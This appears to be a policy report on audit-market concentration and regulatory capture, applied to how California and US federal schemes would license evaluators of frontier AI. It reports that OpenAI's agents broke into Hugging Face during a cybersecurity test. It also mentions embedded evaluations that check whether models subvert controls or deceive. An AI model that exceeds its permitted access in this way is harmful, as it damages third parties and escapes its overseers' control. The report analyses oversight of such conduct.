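In the 1980s, eight accounting firms could audit a large multinational. Two mergers in 1989 created Ernst & Young and Deloitte & Touche, and a third in 1998 created PricewaterhouseCoopers. That left five, and the fifth, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002. GAO measured the share of the top four firms at three points:

| Year | Large firms | Top four's share of public companies | Top four's share of public companies' total sales |
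|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 8 | 51% | 63% |
| 1997 | 6 | 65% | 71% |
| 2002 | 4 | 78% | 99% |

GAO published these figures in July 2003, three months before American auditors had to register, so registration can't have caused any of the increase.

Andersen, Enron's auditor, began to collapse when prosecutors criminally indicted it for obstruction of justice. Partners, staff and clients left within months. Of the 1,085 former clients GAO traced, only 13% moved to a firm outside the Big Four, including just one with assets above $5 billion. The market's concentration index (HHI) rose to 2,566, equivalent to about 3.9 equal-sized firms. US competition authorities at the time regarded anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

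### Why smaller firms couldn't catch up

The partners and officials whom GAO interviewed gave several reasons for the mergers. Clients were expanding abroad and wanted an auditor with offices wherever they operated. Computerised auditing required heavy investment, and a partnership can't raise money by selling shares. Firms also wanted expertise in particular industries, such as Ernst & Whinney's in healthcare and Arthur Young's in technology.

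In 2002, KPMG was the smallest of the Big Four in the United States, but its revenue there of $3.2 billion was eight times that of Grant Thornton, the next largest firm. GAO simulated mergers among the smaller firms and found that the combined firms would still lack the resources to compete for most large clients.

Scale may be enough to explain the Big Four's share. GAO ran a model in which clients choose an auditor purely on price. It predicted that the Big Four would audit 64% of the companies in the sample, and the actual figure was 62.2%. Among companies with assets above $250 million, it predicted 96.3%, and the actual figure was 97%. The close match shows that a market this concentrated could arise even if clients ignored reputation, though it doesn't prove that they do.

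Reputation mattered to clients and their advisers. Of 147 large companies that answered GAO's survey question, 130 would not consider a smaller audit firm, and most of those gave technical skill or knowledge of their industry as a reason. Investment bankers and other advisers hesitated to recommend auditors they didn't know. Liability was mainly a deterrent; many of the eight largest firms below the Big Four told GAO that lawsuits and insurance costs made large public clients less attractive than other ways to grow.

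Licensing is a minor item on GAO's list. An accounting firm that wanted to expand nationally had to get state licences for its staff, an expense that was harder for smaller firms to bear.

High concentration doesn't seem to have raised audit fees much, at least at first. Two academic studies that GAO reviewed found that fees fell from 1989 until the mid-1990s, after the first mergers. *Was It Market Power or Sarbanes Oxley* (Schwartz and Evans, 2011) found in later data that concentration raised fees only for the biggest clients, and that this effect was small compared with that of the extra demand the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created.

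### The Big Four's share by client size

GAO returned to the subject in 2008 and found that the Big Four's share of companies in the smallest size class, below $100 million, fell from 44% in 2002 to 22% in 2006. Their share of companies above $1 billion was 98% in both years. This is evidence that registration did not strengthen the Big Four by removing small competitors, because that should have increased their share most among small companies.

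The Big Four were busy with internal-control audits and gave up many small clients. *Client Selectivity Among Mid-Sized Auditing Firms* (Cullinan and Du, 2012) studied 212 companies that moved from a Big Four firm to a mid-sized or small one in this period. The smaller firms that registered and stayed in the market gained clients while hundreds of others left.

The Big Four's share of total audit fees remained stable from 2003 to 2023, according to *The Landscape of Auditing in U.S. Capital Markets* by Bourveau, Fluharty-Jaidee and colleagues. Over the same period, the four firms lost a substantial part of their business with companies on Nasdaq and in over-the-counter markets, where the smallest public companies trade. By early 2026 they audited about half of SEC-registered companies, excluding shell companies formed to make acquisitions. They audited 88% of companies whose publicly held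 shares are worth at least $700 million, according to data in *CFO*, a business magazine.

The PCAOB's own register gives a misleading picture of these changes. Registrations surged after a 2009 rule brought in auditors of stockbrokers, then fell sharply after 2010, but Bourveau and colleagues found that most of the firms that left had audited hardly any public companies. PCAOB's *Statement on the QC 1000 Adoption*, a board member's dissent from 2024, notes that about 51% of registered firms had done no audit requiring registration in the previous five years, and that some had stopped responding altogether. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes a procedure for removing firms that neither file annual reports nor pay their fees for two years in a row. Readers of California's register of AI auditors will need similar care, because a fall in entries might mean that inactive firms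 had withdrawn.

### Why regulators hesitate to remove one of four

The PCAOB can revoke any firm's registration, but revoking a Big Four firm's would leave hundreds of companies looking for a new auditor, many with very little choice. In GAO's 2003 survey, 94% of large companies said they had three or fewer alternatives. GAO gave the example of an oil company that uses one Big Four firm for its audit and another for internal audit work. The second firm is disqualified from auditing the company because of that work. If a third specialises in small oil companies and doesn't bid, only one candidate remains. If the regulator had just removed that firm, the company could not lawfully get an audit from any firm it considered capable.

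Gerakos and Syverson (2013), in *Competition in the Audit Market*, estimated that American companies would lose well over $1 billion if one of the four dominant audit firms disappeared. This estimate covers only the value of being able to choose that firm and excludes any rise in fees.

Andersen's collapse made prosecutors wary of convicting another large audit firm. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, but the firm had collapsed three years earlier. That same year, KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. The Justice Department let the firm pay $456 million and avoid a trial, and the attorney general cited the harm a conviction could do to innocent employees and the economy. KPMG also kept its registration after some of its staff obtained the PCAOB's confidential inspection plans.

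The SEC seems to have been gentler with large firms more generally. In *The SEC's Enforcement Record against Auditors*, Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) examined cases from 1996 to 2009. After controlling for the severity of the violation and the kind of client, they found that the SEC was significantly less likely to name one of the largest firms as a defendant, and less likely to impose harsher penalties when it did. One plausible reason is that the SEC feared losing another large firm. Another is that large firms can afford better lawyers, and the SEC may avoid cases it expects to lose.

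The FRONTIER Act is meant to remove this discretion by making revocation compulsory once the Under Secretary finds that an IVO has failed. But the Under Secretary still has to make that finding. If only three or four IVOs were licensed, and revoking one licence could leave a developer without an assessor, the easiest course would be to conclude that the failure wasn't serious enough to require revocation.

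### BF Borgers

Regulators can act faster against a small firm, though they acted against BF Borgers only after years of bad audits. In May 2024 the SEC (2024) charged the registered firm and its owner with massive fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. Between January 2021 and June 2023, 369 clients used the firm's audits and reviews in their public filings. At least 75% of those filings relied on work that did not meet PCAOB standards.

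On the owner's instructions, staff copied the previous period's working papers, changed the dates and presented them as evidence of a new audit. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and approvals that nobody had given. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC permanently suspended both from auditing public companies.

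Borgers committed fraud even though it had met the entry requirement and, with so many clients, was almost certainly on the annual inspection schedule. Registration gave the regulator standards to hold Borgers to, but it may also have reassured investors while the fraud continued. The clients had little reason to complain, because they got audit reports for their filings whether or not Borgers had done the work.

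Inspection reports might have warned the public, but studies differ on how much anyone uses them. According to the summary on the Harvard forum, clients don't find them informative because the PCAOB withholds firms' overall ratings and quality-control weaknesses. But Brian Daugherty, a researcher quoted in Compliance Week, found that the smallest auditors lose clients after a bad report, typically to other small firms without one. His finding suggests that publishing results can move business to better auditors, but perhaps only where clients can easily switch.

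### The PCAOB tightens its rules, then reconsiders

In 2024 the PCAOB adopted QC 1000, a standard for audit firms' quality control systems. It applies even to registered firms with no public clients, which must design a compliant system in case they ever need it. The dissenting board member objected that this would drive out firms that might otherwise have started competing. In its economic analysis, the board accepted that some firms could leave, but expected these to be mainly firms with small market shares. It cited some research suggesting that less competition might improve audits, and other research linking less competition to higher fees.

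Some mid-sized firms had already stopped auditing public companies. *Midsized US accounting firms retreat from public company audits* (Foley, Financial Times) reports that Armanino, a top-20 firm that had audited the US arm of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, quit the business. Public company audits brought in only 2% of its revenue, and its chief executive blamed the "current regulatory environment" and changing market conditions. An adviser to the PCAOB replied that auditors must have the necessary expertise and that investors want the higher standards. Both may be right, because a firm that earns 2% of its revenue from a specialised service has little reason to invest in doing it well.

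The PCAOB has since become more concerned about small firms. In August 2025, it set up an advisory group of 12 people from smaller firms (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Forms Resource Group to Address Challenges Facing Small Audit Firms*). That year, the House of Representatives voted to move the PCAOB's work into the SEC, but the Senate left the measure out of the final bill. The PCAOB then proposed to amend QC 1000, and in June 2026 it asked for further comments (PCAOB, 2026, *Supplemental Request for Comment*). Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Proposal Would Preserve Quality and Ease Burdens*, a commentary that favours the amendments, argues that costly rules hurt regional and mid-sized firms most and leave smaller public companies with fewer auditors to choose from.

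### Joint audits in France

Easing rules for small firms doesn't give a multinational a fifth auditor to choose from. France has tried to widen the choice more directly. Since 1966 it has required listed companies to have two auditors from separate firms, and it later extended the rule to other companies that publish group accounts. The two auditors divide the work, review each other's part and sign one opinion for which both are responsible. A company can therefore try a smaller firm while keeping a Big Four auditor, and the smaller firm learns how to audit a large group.

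The rule has helped at least one firm, Mazars (now Forvis Mazars), which audits some of France's largest companies alongside a Big Four firm. Firms of its size rarely get that kind of work in other countries. But French law doesn't require either auditor to be small, and many large companies hire two of the Big Four.

Joint audits also seem to cost more. André, Broye, Pong and Schatt (2016), in *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?*, compared listed companies in France with similar ones in Britain and Italy, where one auditor is enough. The French companies paid significantly more, and their discretionary accruals were no better. Other national differences could explain these results, and accruals don't capture an important benefit of joint audits. If one auditor collapses, the client still has another that knows its business. Denmark decided the cost wasn't worth it and dropped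 its joint-audit requirement in 2005.

### Compulsory rotation

Another remedy forces companies to change auditors. Since 2016 the EU has generally limited an auditor to ten years with the same listed company, bank or insurer. Member states can allow up to 20 years if the company puts the work out to tender, or 24 if it appoints joint auditors. The main aim is to stop auditors from becoming too close to their clients, but supporters also hoped that more frequent tenders would help smaller firms.

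Italy has the longest record of mandatory auditor rotation, dating from the 1970s. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio, 2015) found that new auditors there charged 16% less than normal in their first year, even though they worked 17% more hours. Later fees more than made up for the discount, and clients' reported earnings were of lower quality during the first three years. Large firms can absorb a first-year loss more easily than small ones, so rotation may even favour the Big Four. Gerakos and Syverson estimated that a ten-year limit in the United States would cost companies about $2.7 billion, mainly because many would have to give up an auditor they preferred.

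Britain has had a similar experience. From 2015, companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest on the London Stock Exchange, had to put their audits out to tender at least every ten years. Many changed auditors, but mostly from one Big Four firm to another. In 2019 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that the four still audited 97% of FTSE 350 companies.

### Separating audit from consulting

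Consulting can weaken an auditor's independence because the firm may audit a client leniently to protect a more profitable consulting contract. Consulting grew from 11% of the big American firms' revenue in 1975 to 45% in 1998. Three of the Big Four then sold all or part of their consulting businesses, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted which other services auditors could sell to their audit clients. The firms later rebuilt much of their consulting business with clients they did not audit.

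Restrictions meant to protect auditors' independence may reduce bias, but they also leave companies with fewer auditors to choose from. GAO pointed out that a company can't appoint its current consultant as auditor, so the restrictions can rule out one of the four candidates. The problem would be worse in frontier AI evaluation, where a developer may already have hired several of the few capable organisations to help design its safety tests.

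The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has gone further by asking the Big Four to run their audit practices separately from the rest of the firm by June 2024. Audit partners' profits now broadly reflect the audit practice's own earnings, so consulting can't subsidise their pay. The change may make auditors more willing to challenge a client, but it doesn't create another large audit firm. EY planned a full worldwide split but abandoned it in April 2023, when its partners couldn't agree on the terms.

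### British reform stalls

The construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, months after KPMG approved its accounts, and Britain began to consider stronger measures. The Competition and Markets Authority recommended compulsory joint audits for most FTSE 350 companies, with at least one auditor from outside the Big Four. In 2021 the government proposed a milder version called managed shared audit, in which a Big Four firm would keep overall responsibility but a smaller firm would audit a meaningful share of the client's subsidiaries. The government also wanted a reserve power to cap the Big Four's share of the market.

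A cap would guarantee work for smaller firms, but some large companies would have to hire an auditor they consider less capable. Shared audit would let smaller firms build experience first, though it might leave them permanently with the simplest subsidiaries. In its 2008 report, GAO found that proposals for reducing concentration in the United States also had significant disadvantages.

Britain has tried neither measure. In July 2024 the government promised a draft bill to replace the FRC with a stronger regulator, but in January 2026 ministers said they would not go ahead with it. Smaller firms have won some FTSE 350 clients since 2019, mostly the smaller companies in the index, but the Big Four still collect nearly all the fees.

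## How incumbents, clients and governments can capture an accreditation scheme

Registration did little to create the Big Four's dominance of financial audit, but other rules about who may do a job have plainly favoured particular firms, sometimes at those firms' request. Capture steers a scheme away from the public interest. If a scheme for AI auditors were captured, the likeliest beneficiaries would be established audit firms, AI developers and governments, which want different things. An audit firm gains from having fewer rivals, while a developer can accept any number of auditors as long as it may choose a lenient one.

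### Stigler's theory and its critics

In the classic account of regulatory capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because only the state can lawfully keep competitors out. Small groups also organise more easily than large ones when each of their members has more at stake. Suppose a strict licence would raise the profits of ten established audit firms by $1 million a year each and cost 10,000 client companies $1,500 a year each. The clients would lose $15 million a year in total, while the firms would gain $10 million. But each firm could justify spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on lobbying, whereas a client could spend $1,500 just to have a lawyer read the bill.

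Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Consistent with the theory, states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where railways had longer hauls and so faced less competition from trucks. States also allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better, but a government serving the public would do that too.

Sam Peltzman refined Stigler's theory in 1976. Politicians need votes from consumers as well as support from industry, so they rarely give an industry everything it wants. Two years later Congress began deregulating airlines against most airlines' wishes, which was hard to explain with Stigler's version. Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), complain that scholars diagnose capture too readily, often only because an industry likes a rule. They ask for proof that the rule moved away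 from the public interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry intended and worked for this shift. Carpenter had earlier shown that a regulator can favour older firms without being captured, because it knows their work and needs less time to approve them. An honest accreditor of AI auditors might easily favour older audit firms for the same reason.

Some cases pass this demanding test. Starting in 2006, North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent at least 47 letters ordering teeth-whitening businesses to stop. Most dentists who had complained about these businesses were worried about low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

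### California's exemption for accountants

AB 1405, which sets up California's register of AI auditors, treats accountants differently from other auditors, according to the text in CalMatters's record. Licensed accountants and accounting firms must also register and pay the fee. But the act deems them to meet two sets of requirements that bind other auditors if they follow the state's accountancy law and the ethics code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

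The rules for audit reports differ between accountants and other auditors. Other auditors must list any gaps in the evidence or access they had and, where appropriate, suggest a remedy for each deficiency. An accountant's report must cover the same subject matter but can follow the profession's own format.

The other set, headed "independence, objectivity and integrity", also includes the duties to put a competent team on each audit and to follow any further professional standards that the Government Operations Agency adopts. On a plain reading, accountants are deemed to satisfy those duties too. If the agency later required every audit team to include someone with two years' experience of testing AI models, a specialist firm would have to comply, while an accounting firm could rely on its profession's general rule about competence.

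The exemption is therefore worth little while registration requires only a form and a fee, but it would become valuable if the agency set stricter requirements. Accounting firms would have no reason to resist such a change and some reason to lobby for it.

The act also handles complaints against accountants differently. If the agency determines that an accountant in good standing has violated the act, it must notify the accountant and the California Board of Accountancy. The board then investigates under its existing procedures and reports its findings to the agency. The agency apparently has to find a violation before the board looks into it, which is an odd order. The act leaves unclear whether the agency may remove the accountant from the register while the board investigates.

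There is a reasonable case for all this. Accountants already answer to a regulator that can take away their licence, and with it most of their income, while a specialist evaluator struck off the AI register could still do any work the register doesn't cover. Having two regulators apply two independence codes to the same audit would add cost without clearly catching more misconduct, and the board had warned lawmakers about that kind of duplication. The board is also not much like North Carolina's dental board, because members of the public hold eight of its 15 seats.

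However, an accounting licence is no evidence that its holder knows anything about AI. The board has always dealt with financial statements and tax returns, and would need outside help to judge whether an auditor had tested a chatbot's safeguards properly. The accountants' code also allows many conflicts of interest if there are safeguards, whereas AB 1405 forbids them, so the code might let a firm audit controls it had helped to design when AB 1405 would not. Specialists can't easily claim the exemption, because California generally requires licensed accountants to own most of an accounting firm. Nor does a licence guarantee honest audits, since BF Borgers, a firm of licensed accountants, faked them for hundreds of clients.

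The exemption first appeared in the bill's 2026 amendments, after pressure from more than one side. In a letter reproduced in the Assembly privacy committee's July 2026 analysis of SB 813, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups had opposed AB 1405 partly because they wanted "standards-bound professionals" with certificates and a duty of confidentiality. Accountants fit that description better than anyone else in the market. The groups represent the auditors' future clients, so their preference is some evidence of capture, but it falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's test. Avoiding double regulation is a legitimate aim, but a narrower clause could have achieved it by exempting accountants from the general independence rules while still holding them to future standards on AI competence.

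### Who writes the criteria: the drafting of SB 813

The power to decide who is qualified to verify AI systems in California changed hands several times before SB 813 passed. In early 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of an unrelated bill, about how long occupational therapists must keep records, with a plan for AI.

| Version | Who would set the bar for verifiers | What certification or an audit would be worth in court |
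|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | The Attorney General would designate private bodies, which would write their own safety standards | A defence against liability, which a committee weakened to a presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A state commission would designate IVOs after judging their plans | Nothing specified |
| July 2026 | A seven-member commission would write audit standards and criteria for IVOs | Relevant but not conclusive |
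| Enacted, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency writes the criteria, with input from working groups | Relevant but not conclusive |

Senator Jerry McNerney's office described the private bodies in the bill's first version as nonprofit panels with voluntary standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, is a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. According to CalMatters's history of the bill, three consumer and children's groups opposed it, objecting that it seemed to require the Attorney General to designate at least one body even if no applicant was good enough. They also wrote that perhaps only the sponsor could meet the bill's requirements. That claim about the sponsor was speculation, but a law that only its own sponsor could satisfy would be close to Stigler's idea of regulation. The Senate's judiciary analysts worried that competing certifiers would lower their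 standards to win clients. Fathom instead predicted a "race to the top" in which developers would compete to earn the certificate.

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, complained that industry would have too little say. The Senate floor analysis from January 2026 lists two business groups, the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, as opponents of the bill, alongside the Consumer Attorneys of California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Fathom compared its verifiers to the private board that writes American accounting standards, and TechNet replied that the plan lacked clear incentives and sufficient guardrails.

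The seven-member commission of summer 2026 was the most carefully balanced version, with two seats for AI businesses, one large and one small, and one each for an academic, civil society, workers, the accountancy board and the Attorney General. Encode, an AI safety group, noticed that the Governor would appoint five of the seven members and asked lawmakers to share the appointments so that no single branch of government had undue influence. The bill's author agreed to give two seats to the legislature.

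Another amendment at the same hearing, which drew less attention, gave the seat meant for the president of the accountancy board, a regulator, to a practising accountant who "represents the accounting and auditing profession." This would have given auditors a vote on the rules that govern them.

The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven-member commission could know enough to write standards for every industry that uses AI. Legislative analysts estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and the state's technology department feared overlap with its own work. On 24 August lawmakers dropped the commission and gave its remaining duties to the Government Operations Agency. The agency must consult working groups, and the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* requires these to include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors and AI safety experts."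 The July draft did not include this requirement.

The companies that IVOs will assess therefore have a guaranteed place in the discussion of who may assess them. This is reasonable because their engineers know more than almost anyone about how the models work, and requiring engineers from competing companies stops one developer from dominating. But competitors can share an interest in cheap, undemanding audits. The law sets no ratio of company engineers to safety experts, and nothing prevents the safety experts from also working for a developer. Consumer groups and labour, which would each have had a vote on the commission, can now expect only consultation "as appropriate."

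The Alliance for Secure AI had praised the bill because a standing body would write the safety standards, but the final version dropped that provision. Encode still supported it, as did Fathom and Anthropic, whose models IVOs may one day assess. The Business Software Alliance, the only opponent still on the final list, said the law was premature and lacked safeguards to ensure IVOs would be competent.

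Industry opposed the commission and the commission disappeared, but cost and bureaucratic rivalry could explain this just as well as capture. It is also hard to say that the public lost, because the commission might itself have been captured and the agency has not yet written any criteria.

### A designation for firms that were already famous

For decades, American credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, had an official designation that came with hardly any criteria. In 1975 the SEC let stockbrokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, but only if the ratings came from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations." SEC staff immediately gave this designation to Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Regulators of banks, insurers and money-market funds later relied on it too.

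The SEC did not define the term or create a formal application process. Its staff mainly asked whether investors across the country already accepted an agency's ratings. But investors who needed ratings to satisfy a regulator could not use those of an agency without the designation, so new agencies struggled to gain national recognition. Staff admitted four more agencies between 1982 and 1992, but by the end of 2000 mergers had left only the original three.

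The three firms need not have planned this. They had led the market for decades before 1975, and the SEC probably just wanted ratings it could trust. The designation protected their existing dominance, much as an uncaptured regulator would in Carpenter's account.

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced SEC staff discretion with an application and published requirements. An agency needed three years in the business and, in most cases, letters from ten large institutional investors who had used its ratings. The SEC had 90 days to approve an application or start proceedings to refuse it. Congress also barred the SEC from regulating the agencies' methods. Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors instead of bond issuers, first applied in 1998 and was recognised in December 2007. Within about two years of the act, there were ten recognised agencies.

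The market changed much less than the list of agencies did. More than a decade later, the original three still issued about 95% of outstanding ratings, although newer agencies did better in niches such as securities backed by loans. More competition didn't reliably improve quality either. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that where Fitch gained market share, the other two agencies' ratings became more generous to issuers and predicted defaults less well. Issuers could switch to another agency, so each agency had reason to please them.

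SB 813 leaves the definition of a qualified IVO to an agency, and the FRONTIER Act requires annual auditors to have "demonstrated competence." If officials interpreted either standard to mean that auditors must be well known, they would repeat the mistake made with credit ratings in 1975. Published criteria and a deadline for decisions would help new evaluators get in, but experience in the ratings market suggests they would do little to reduce leniency.

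### When the developer pays

The 24 August version of SB 813 defined an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses. Two days later, lawmakers removed financial dependence from the definition. The enacted law instead requires the agency to consider whether an IVO's financial relationships affect its judgement, and lets the company pay the IVO at reasonable market rates.

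Some change was probably necessary, since a literal ban on financial dependence might have ruled out any auditor that took a fee from its client. But lawmakers could have allowed fees while capping the share of an IVO's income that comes from one developer. Without a cap, an evaluator that earns 80% of its revenue from a single company could qualify if it persuades the agency that its judgement is unaffected. This is plausible because there are so few frontier developers to work for.

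An evaluator that refuses a developer's fees could still be unable to afford its work without free access to the developer's models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to *In The News*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, METR's investigation of the incident used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free. METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

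Pooled funding and random assignment of auditors could weaken this dependence. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposals include pooled or government funding for evaluators and suggest exploring a licence for them. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for the auditor that asks for the least.

### The KPMG leak

People who move between auditors, regulators and clients take knowledge with them, and the prospect of a job can affect how they behave before they leave. The KPMG leak involved both. By 2015, PCAOB inspectors had found many faults in KPMG's audits. The firm hired one of the inspectors, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits his former colleagues planned to inspect that year. A second PCAOB employee passed information to KPMG and then joined the firm too. A third, who hoped for a job there, supplied lists for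 later inspections.

KPMG staff reviewed the files on the lists and revised some of them after the firm had issued its audit opinions, so the inspectors were grading work that had been revised for the inspection. The firm reported the leak in 2017, after one of its partners raised the alarm. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and over cheating by its staff in internal training exams.

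A few employees with secrets to sell were enough to defeat the regulator's inspections, even though neither its rules nor its leadership had been captured. An accreditor that checks frontier evaluators would hold similar secrets, such as which evaluations it planned to repeat, and its staff would have the specialised skills that the evaluators recruit for.

Research on job moves in general is more mixed. A study of SEC lawyers by deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that those who later left for private law firms had mostly been tougher in their cases, perhaps because winning made them more attractive to employers. But *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that rating analysts tended to inflate their future employers' ratings shortly before moving. The findings may differ because a law firm wants someone who knows how to win, while a company that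 issues bonds benefits from a good rating.

An AI evaluator who hopes to work for the developer under review has a conflict of interest, and developers pay far more than most evaluation organizations can. California dropped a proposed one-year ban on auditors taking jobs with companies they had audited. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers. But a long ban would discourage good people from becoming evaluators, which matters in such a small field.

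### Developers as gatekeepers

A developer can choose who evaluates it, even if the law gives it no say, because it controls access. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Severe dangers may also appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo Research sells evaluations and would gain from wider access, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

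In September 2026 leading developers promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was the first to do so, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had such access. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

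OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also provide for dispute resolution, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Each assessor has a separate agreement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of its people work inside OpenAI to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research also secured the right to disclose the conditions it worked under and what it could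 not examine. This is useful because readers can't allow for restrictions they don't know about.

The pilot falls short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it didn't meet the pledge, but called the partners credible and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything.

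Once serious evaluation requires inside access, a developer's choice of evaluator starts to work like a licence. Evaluators without that access can still test the public product, much as an unregistered accountant can still read a company's published accounts. But the evaluators that developers choose gain experience nobody else can get, which helps them show the "demonstrated competence" that future laws will require. They are also the obvious experts for a state agency to invite to its AI safety working groups. By the time California designates its first IVO, Anthropic and OpenAI may in practice have already chosen many of the organisations that the state will designate.

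This private licence lacks the protections of a public one. Before California removes an auditor from its register, it must explain why in writing and give the auditor a chance to respond, whereas a developer can reject an evaluator without giving reasons or allowing an appeal. The developer doesn't need to revoke the licence, because a contract of six weeks or four months soon expires. An evaluator that wants a second contract therefore has a reason to be less blunt in its first report.

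So far there is little evidence that developers use this power to punish critics. OpenAI chose METR even though METR had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, which embarrassed OpenAI. METR has also partly addressed the problem of redactions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. But outsiders seldom learn when a developer never invites an evaluator, or when an evaluator decides to leave something out.

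Anthropic's comparison of embedded AI evaluators with bank examiners also applies to the risk of capture, though Anthropic may not have intended that. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who had become deferential to the banks where they worked, and quoted one employee who had seen capture "set in" within three weeks. The examiners became deferential without being bribed, because they sat among the bankers, depended on them for information and wanted to stay on good terms. Embedded AI evaluators will share offices with people who have similar training and often the same worries about AI, which could make it even harder to keep a distance. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also says that embedding evaluators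 may achieve little if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

### Governments and disfavoured evaluators

A public licence would shift some of this power from developers to officials, who have interests of their own. A government may want a domestic company to release a model quickly, or may dislike an evaluator that has criticised its policies. No government has yet licensed a frontier evaluator, so the evidence on how officials might exclude evaluators comes from other fields where officials decide whose judgement is accepted.

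The closest precedent for government capture is American college accreditation. Students can use federal aid only at colleges with an accreditor that the Department of Education recognises. In 2016 the Obama administration withdrew recognition from the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools, which had approved campuses of two large for-profit chains that collapsed. After a court found that officials had ignored relevant evidence, the first Trump administration restored recognition in 2018, and the Biden administration ended it again in 2022. The council's record was poor enough to justify losing recognition, but the decision was reversed under each new president. In April 2025 President Trump went further and ordered the department to act against accreditors whose diversity standards it considered unlawful. Supporters saw this as enforcing civil rights law and critics saw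 it as political control of universities, but either way a president was using the power to recognise accreditors to influence what they required.

Retaliation by a government is much easier to suspect than to prove. Egan-Jones, a small rating agency, lowered the US government's credit rating in July 2011 and again in April 2012. Later that month the SEC brought a case against it, and in January 2013 Egan-Jones lost official recognition for its ratings of governments and asset-backed securities for at least 18 months. Some people suspected retaliation, but the SEC said it acted because Egan-Jones had exaggerated its experience when it applied for recognition. Egan-Jones settled without admitting or denying this, and the timing is consistent with both explanations.

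The AI schemes differ considerably in how much room they leave for government capture. AB 1405 leaves little at present, because the agency can't reject a complete application on the merits. SB 813 leaves more. Its grounds for suspending an IVO will include conduct that "reasonably calls into question" the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence, and an official could stretch that to cover an unwelcome report. Encode had objected to a commission on which the Governor would fill five of the seven seats. The final law gives the decision to an agency head whom the Governor alone chooses, subject to Senate confirmation.

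The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would give officials the most discretion. Its test of independence from the whole AI industry would let an official overlook a favoured evaluator's ties and count the same ties against a critic. This is conjecture, and a rejected applicant could probably challenge the decision in court. But a lawsuit might take a year or more, and a small evaluator with no licence and no clients may go out of business before it ends.

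## How auditing work moves abroad or outside the rules

Auditors and their clients can escape an approval rule in four ways. An auditor can seek approval in a more lenient country. An approved auditor can send the work to staff or subcontractors abroad. A client can relocate. The auditor and client can also call the work something other than an audit. AI auditing meets the conditions for some of these methods much better than for others.

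| Channel | What it needs | Does AI auditing meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in a lenient country | Approvals that count across borders, from approvers that differ in strictness | Partly. EU designations and accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cross borders, but California's approvals cover only California law |
| Work sent abroad | Work that people can do remotely, and weak checks on who does it | Largely, for tests that need only online access to a model; much less for work inside a developer's offices |
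| Client relocates | A law that depends on where the client is based, not where it sells | Rarely. The main laws follow the market |
| Work renamed | A narrow legal definition, and a client that doesn't need the official label | Yes, for most voluntary work |

### Device makers could choose any certifier in Europe

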